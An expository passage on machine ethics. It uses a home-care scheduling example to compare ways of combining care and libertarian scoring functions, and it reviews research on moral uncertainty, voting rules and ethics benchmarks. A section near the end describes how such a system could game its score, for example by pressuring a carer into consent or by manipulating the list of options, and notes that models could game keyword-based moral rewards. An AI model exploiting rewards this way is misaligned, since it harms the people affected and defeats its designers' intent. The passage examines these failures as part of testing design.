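q = 0.9 − g ÷ (2λ), or 0 if that is negative

With λ at 5 and g, the reward for lying, at 1, the system is honest 80 percent of the time. If g rises to 9, it is never honest. A virtue is supposed to survive a change of incentives, but here a large enough reward for lying eliminates honesty, and the reward needed is proportional to λ. Even a very large λ only brings the system up to the prior's 90 percent, so it lies one time in ten whatever the reward. The designer could set the prior at 100 percent, but few virtues call for the same act every time. Kindness sometimes calls for a firm word and sometimes for silence,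 and a designer who knows how often a good person chooses each still knows little about when to choose it.

Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that the test used a highly simplified setting with a single agent, and that good priors are hard to write for complex problems. They propose judging systems by how well a disposition lasts when the rewards reverse or the system gets new partners. In the example above, raising g from 1 to 9 is such a test, and the system fails it. The test still can't show whether a system reports missed visits because clients depend on the record or because its training made honesty a habit, a difference that matters a great deal to many virtue ethicists.

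Ghasemi and Crowley also leave open whether any of these methods can avoid turning ethical guidance back into a single reward. If none can, they think the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

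## Combining the frameworks and testing the result

An agency that takes both care and property seriously has two functions that give conflicting results for the same rota. In the hours example, the care function ranks C first and the libertarian function ranks A first. The designer needs a way to choose between them, and then evidence that the finished function works as intended.

### Moral and social aggregation

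Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation, which is easy to confuse with it. Moral aggregation combines the features that matter about an option, such as needs met and hours taken, into an overall judgement. Social aggregation combines different people's judgements, for example through a vote. A system that weighs Ana's needs against Ben's contract requires moral aggregation even if only its designer has an opinion.

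Their example is a content filter that has to decide whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Censoring it has one point in its favour, protecting children. Leaving it up has two, public access and the historical record. A filter that counts favourable points leaves the picture up. If an option needs two favourable points to be permissible, only leaving it up qualifies. But if one unfavourable point rules an option out, there may be no permissible option, because each has an unfavourable point. The filter then needs a fallback, such as asking a person or putting off the decision.

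Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking the public what a system should do doesn't remove such choices, though developers often hope it will. Someone still has to decide whose views to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them. If the three clients voted on Ben's spare hours, he would probably lose two to one every week, and a libertarian would object to holding the vote at all. Baum and Slavkovik would let each person decide some matters alone, as Sen's condition of minimal liberalism does. For instance, someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude images, whatever other users think.

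### Weighted scores

Suppose nobody can reach Ben, so E is not available. The care function adds up the shares of need met and the value of familiar carers, and the libertarian function counts the hours taken without consent. The designer rescales each function so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0.

| Option | Libertarian score | Care score | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
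| A: contracts | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |
| B: equal shares | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 4 |
| C: reassigned hours, familiar carers | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| D: reassigned hours, strangers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

If L is the libertarian score, K the care score and w the weight on libertarianism, the combined score is

S(x) = w·L(x) + (1 − w)·K(x)

B wins when w is between 3/7 and 9/17, or about 0.43 and 0.53. Above that range A wins, and below it C wins. D never wins, because C is at least as good on both scores.

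Philosophers who study moral uncertainty read w as a credence, meaning how strongly the designer (or the public) believes in a theory. They call the method maximising expected choiceworthiness. Baum and Slavkovik give a version that also covers uncertainty about the facts:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

The sum runs over every combination of a possible situation c and a theory v, and Pr(c, v) is the probability of that combination. Suppose there is a chance q that Ben has already agreed to any reassignment in a message nobody has read. If he has, no option takes anything from him, and all four options get a libertarian score of 1. With equal weights, C overtakes B once q passes 1/4. A libertarian could fairly object that a one-in-four chance that Ben agreed does not count as partial consent.

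### Comparing units

Without the rescaling, the result depends on the unit of measurement. The libertarian score runs from −6 to 0 hours and the care score from 2.35 to 3.35, and B wins only when w is between about 0.11 and 0.16. If the designer records the time taken in minutes instead of hours, A wins as soon as w passes 0.003, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out the same problem and doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology have any common scale. In the extreme case, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) calls fanaticism, a theory with very little credence dominates the total because its numbers are huge. For example, suppose the designer gives 99 percent credence to the care function and 1 percent to an absolutist theory that scores any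 taking at −1,000 and everything else at 0. C then scores 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and A wins with 0.

Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst available options matters equally under both theories. If the system were taking four or six minutes from Ben instead of four or six hours, the libertarian scores would still be 1, 1/3 and 0, so the system would protect six minutes of his time as firmly as six hours.

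### Votes, bargains and constraints

We can avoid comparing units by using only the order in which each framework ranks the options. Borda voting gives an option 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last, and tied options split the points. B comes second in both rankings and wins with 4 points. But its win depends on including D, which could never win itself. Without D, A, B and C tie with 2 points each.

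Another approach treats the frameworks as parties to a bargain and maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If failure gives each framework its worst score, 0, the product is 0.25 for B and 0 for the other options, so B wins. The agency could raise the product slightly, to 0.28, by honouring the contracts one week in four and sharing equally in the other three. If the contracts instead stand until both sides agree to change them, any change lowers the libertarian score, so A stays. The outcome depends on the fallback, as it often does when people bargain.

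A designer can also use one framework as a constraint and the other to choose among the options that meet it. If the constraint is consent, only A meets it. If the constraint comes from care ethics and requires that everyone get at least half of what they need from someone they know, B and C meet it. The libertarian function then ranks B above C because B takes less from Ben.

| Method | Choice |
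|---|---|
| Weighted scores, w = 0.4 | C |
| Weighted scores, w = 0.5 | B |
| Weighted scores, w = 0.6 | A |
| Borda | B |
| Bargain, with each framework's worst score as the fallback | B |
| Bargain, with the contracts as the fallback | A |
| Consent as a constraint, then care | A |
| Care minimum as a constraint, then libertarian score | B |

B looks like the natural compromise partly because of which other options are available. Suppose the system could also take two hours from Ben and give both to Cleo, leaving Ana with 2 hours, Ben with 6 and Cleo with 4. This option has a libertarian score of 2/3 and a care score of 0.5. It beats every other option when w is between 0.43 and 0.6, and with this option available, B is never the sole winner at any weight. So it is worth searching for better options before arguing about weights.

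When the leading scores are close, the system should probably ask someone. With equal weights, B is ahead of A and C by only 0.04, much less than the uncertainty in the inputs. Systems built on language models may not ask unprompted. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that such models expressed indecision far less often than people did when allocating scarce organs, even when a coin flip was one of the choices.

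### Experiments with several moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman trained reinforcement-learning agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only people the agent itself harms.

They first tried Nash voting, which is named after Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product. Each theory has its own program, which gets the same total number of votes as the others and learns to use them to raise that theory's score. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the winning action. When there was only one decision, the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track, because neither program had a reason to save votes. When a second trolley problem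 followed, with the stakes still unknown, the programs saved some votes on minor decisions.

Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In one test, the agent could push a large man onto the track (−1 on the utilitarian score, −4 on the deontological score), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). Diverting the trolley is a sensible middle course when X is large, but apart from minor artefacts the agent never chose it.

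The other method, variance voting, does not allow tactical voting. Before applying the credences, it subtracts each theory's average score from that theory's scores and divides the results by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In the hours example, this moves the range in which B wins to between about 0.45 and 0.55. In the trolley tests, variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were similar, and its choices also depended on how many people were at risk.

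Its weakness is that bad options can change the agent's choice even when it never picks them. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 on the utilitarian scale and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never pressed it, but did nothing about the trolley more often than before. Without the button, an agent making a single decision with ten people on the track diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. With the button, the credence has to be above 77 percent, because the button widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and ten becomes small by comparison.

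Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule without an element of chance can at once respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving all the power to one voter. Variance voting respects unanimity, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect but have not proved that Nash voting instead ignores irrelevant options. Their toy-world experiments are good evidence about voting rules, but little evidence of how such a system would behave in the real world, where someone would first have to write the scores.

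*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a later approach in which the designer ranks the theories, with ties allowed, and needs no credences. The system evaluates its choice in hindsight from each possible outcome, checking whether the outcome violates a theory and whether another action would have been less likely to do so. It then picks the plan with the lowest probability of justified regret. In the paper's test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16 percent chance of surviving. With each death counted as −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has −5, even though stealing may kill Carla, so a utilitarian would steal. Under a theory that forbids theft, Hal would have reason to regret stealing whatever the outcome,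 so the decision depends heavily on how the theories are ranked. The method always returns a plan, even where a strict constraint would rule out every option.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences in ethical theories should depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for the insulin is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 for the left room only, then rescale the credences to sum to 1. A starting credence of 0.6 falls to about 0.13 for the left room and stays at 0.6 for the right room.

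They prove that this can make a system reject an option that scores highest under every theory. In one of their examples, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under a theory that calculates consequences case by case. Under a mostly rule-based theory, the rooms score 4 and 3, so the left room is better under both. The robot's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when it evaluates the left room, which gives a total of 2.2. For the right room, the credences are 0.13 and 0.87, which gives 2.61, so the robot goes right.

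Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and think it may not be a fault. The result looks more like another problem with units. The right room wins only because the robot judges it mainly by the theory under which everything scores high. If each theory's scores for the two rooms were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the left room would score 1 under both theories and win whatever the robot's credences. With more than two options, the paradox could still recur.

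### Paired cases

A designer who has chosen a welfare function should first test it on pairs of cases that differ only in what matters under a given framework.

| Pair | The only difference | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | Whether familiar carers come | A care function puts C higher |
| C and E | Whether Ben agreed | A libertarian function puts E higher |
| C and a reworded record of C | The wording | No function changes its score |

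The utilitarian sum fails on the first two pairs, and the care and libertarian functions each pass only one of them. With equal weights, the combined function scores D at 0.2, C at 0.5 and E at 1, so it gets both pairs right.

The reworded pair matters most if a language model reads the carers' notes and fills in the inputs. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers reversed language models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) similarly tests whether a model told to follow one ethical stance does so consistently when the prompt varies but the moral conflict stays the same.

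Another test is to delete the record of Ben's answer. A good system should detect that information is missing and request it instead of guessing a score. *Discerning What Matters* finds that few studies check whether models detect when they need more information.

### Pareto violations, cycles and invented numbers

The next check is whether the function ever ranks an outcome that is worse for people above a better one. With equal weights, the combined function ranks B above C, although Ana has more of her need met in C and the other two have all of theirs met in both. If each client also gets some money in C, and a dollar adds 0.01 to anyone's well-being, then on a fixed scale the combined function still ranks B higher until the gift reaches about $2.78 each.

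Under Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, some conflicts of this sort are unavoidable, so finding one does not prove the function is broken. The test shows how much everyone may have to lose before the system yields, and people can then judge whether that is too much.

A tester can look for cycles like the ones Sher found by running the system through long series of small changes and checking whether it ever returns to its starting point while recording improvements along the way. Fixed scores can't produce a cycle, but if the system rescales its scores for each set of options, its choices can still be inconsistent. With w at 0.51, the system chooses B from the full list. If A and B are the only options, A gets a libertarian score of 1 and B a care score of 1, so A wins by 0.51 to 0.49. The tester should therefore repeat each choice with some of the losing options removed.

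The designer should also vary every invented number to see which ones affect the choice. Varying the 0.2 for each familiar carer between 0 and 1/3 changes only D's score, and D loses to C anyway.

Above 1/3, D becomes the worst option for care, which stretches the care scale and brings A, B and C closer together on it. With equal weights, A wins once each tie is worth more than 0.375. A designer who decides that familiar carers matter more would then find the system leaving Ana with two hours of help. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance, instead of taking them from the available options, removes this effect.

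### Review by adherents and by the people affected

People who hold a theory should check its scores before they see which option wins. A strict libertarian might object that B deserves 0 because taking four hours is theft, just as taking six is. If the designer agrees, B cannot win at any weight. C wins when w is below 0.5, and A wins when it is above. The compromise therefore depends on assuming that taking less is less wrong, which many libertarians would accept but some would not.

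The people affected can judge other things, such as whether the rota works and whether the inputs describe their lives. But someone has to decide who counts as affected. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the problem of standing. He argues that designers have to settle it at the start, because even a vote on who may vote needs an initial set of voters. In one of his examples, a self-driving car learns from its occupants whether to drive fast or save energy. People outside the car have no say, although the choice affects the environment they live in. Similarly, a home-help agency that consults only its clients leaves out the carers and everyone on the waiting list.

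Averaging all these reviews into one approval rating would be a mistake. If libertarians reject the consent score and clients like the rota, the designer needs to know both facts, and an average would hide them. Averaging would also bring back the problem of choosing weights, which the review was supposed to examine.

### Looking for ways to game the score

The last step is to search for outcomes that score well but that nobody would want. A tester can use a separate program to look for the highest-scoring outcomes in a simulation, then ask people to inspect them. Ghasemi and Crowley warn that using a single reward to stand in for ethics invites perverse incentives, and there are several in the hours example.

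- Keeping a bad carer. The tester plants a carer who bullies Ana in the simulated records, lets her complaints reach the system only some of the time, and sees how long the carer stays.
- Pressing Ben to consent. With equal weights, a recorded yes raises the best available score from 0.54 to 1. If each request has a 5 percent chance of wearing him down, ten requests have a 40 percent chance. The agency can remove the incentive by treating his first refusal as final for, say, six months.
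- Adding trivial options. In the Borda vote, B beats C by 4 points to 3.5. Now add two copies of C in which the carers come at slightly less convenient times, and suppose both still rank above B for care. With six options on the list, C gets 6.5 points and B gets 6. Whoever writes the menu can therefore choose the winner.
- Adding terrible options. Suppose the list includes taking all eight of Ben's hours, with Ana getting 8, Cleo 4 and Ben none. This option can't win, but it makes taking six hours look moderate, and the range in which B wins moves from 0.43–0.53 to 0.50–0.60. At a weight of 0.45, the system switches from B to C.

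Models can also game rewards for moral reasoning. *MoralReason* (2025) trained language models to reason in utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based ways, using a reward based partly on keywords. The paper acknowledges that this reward may not fully capture moral nuance. A model could presumably earn some of it by mentioning duty often, regardless of what it recommended.

### A case study: the Ethical Decision Head

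In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report an attempt to train and test moral theories in a self-driving car. Their component takes over when braking can't prevent a crash, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 crash scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is described by 40 numbers, such as speed and how many pedestrians are in each path.

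A rulebook supplies the correct answers. The utilitarian answer is the action that harms the fewest pedestrians, which is swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer is always to stay on course.

The training reward gave a weight of 0.3 to basic safety and 0.7 to a model of human preferences. To build the preference model, the researchers showed two college-age raters pairs of outcomes and asked which was more ethical. Neither rater had studied moral philosophy.

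The utilitarian version trained this way matched the rulebook in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5 percent). It never swerved left, although that was the right answer half the time. When the researchers dropped the preference model and rewarded the system directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. No whole number of cases out of 40 gives that percentage, so it can't be a score on those 40 cases alone and may not be directly comparable with the first figure. The Kantian version reliably learned to stay on course.

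Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over reducing casualties, and that the system faithfully learned human ethics as people practise it. Their own evidence makes this doubtful, because they also say that the preference model overfitted to noise in the ratings, and a system that learned noise did not faithfully learn anybody's ethics. They acknowledge that two raters are too few to separate individual quirks from common views, and that they kept no statistics on how much the people applying the rulebook agreed.

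The labels also measure less than their names suggest. A program that ignores the road and always stays on course gets a perfect Kantian score, so Mbrice and colleagues treat that condition only as a check that the training works. It is also doubtful that Kant would accept the rule as his own. Under the label, the car should carry on towards the pedestrians even if it could swerve into an empty lane. The researchers' optional Kantian penalty, off by default, conflicts with the label in this easy case, because it applied only to swerves that hit someone and so would have allowed this one.

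The utilitarian score of 42.5 percent mainly measures how far a system trained on two people's preferences departs from a rulebook those people never agreed to follow. That is a useful warning for a designer who wants a system to follow a specific theory but plans to train it on public feedback. The score does not show whether the raters' ethics are better than the rulebook's.

### Do ethics benchmarks assume the answer?

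In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark scores a system's answers to a set of test cases, so it needs correct answers to compare them with. Calling an answer morally correct assumes that there are moral facts and that the people who wrote the test know them, and philosophers disagree about both assumptions.

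Much of their criticism concerns moral dilemmas. Philosophers design these to bring out conflicts between theories, so a dilemma has no right answer to score a system against. Some researchers take answers from surveys instead, such as the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare. Agreement with the survey shows that a system matches what those people said on average, but not what the car ought to do. A company could still advertise a high score as proof that its car is more ethical than a rival's.

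LaCroix and Luccioni add that real life contains too many rare situations for any test set to cover, so even if there were moral facts, a system could pass every test and then do something terrible in a case nobody had thought of. This is a serious problem, but it applies to all safety testing, and engineers don't usually conclude from it that testing is impossible.

The argument about moral facts is strong against a test that claims to measure how ethical a system is, but much weaker against the paired cases, because a libertarian function ought to separate C from E whether or not libertarianism is true. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves suggest talking about values instead of ethics, so that people have to state which values they mean and whose they are. An agency can therefore report that its function correctly ordered 97 of 100 pairs that differed only in consent, and name the libertarians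 who wrote the pairs. Even a perfect score would not show that a care ethicist is wrong to say consent should count for less when Ana can't wash herself.
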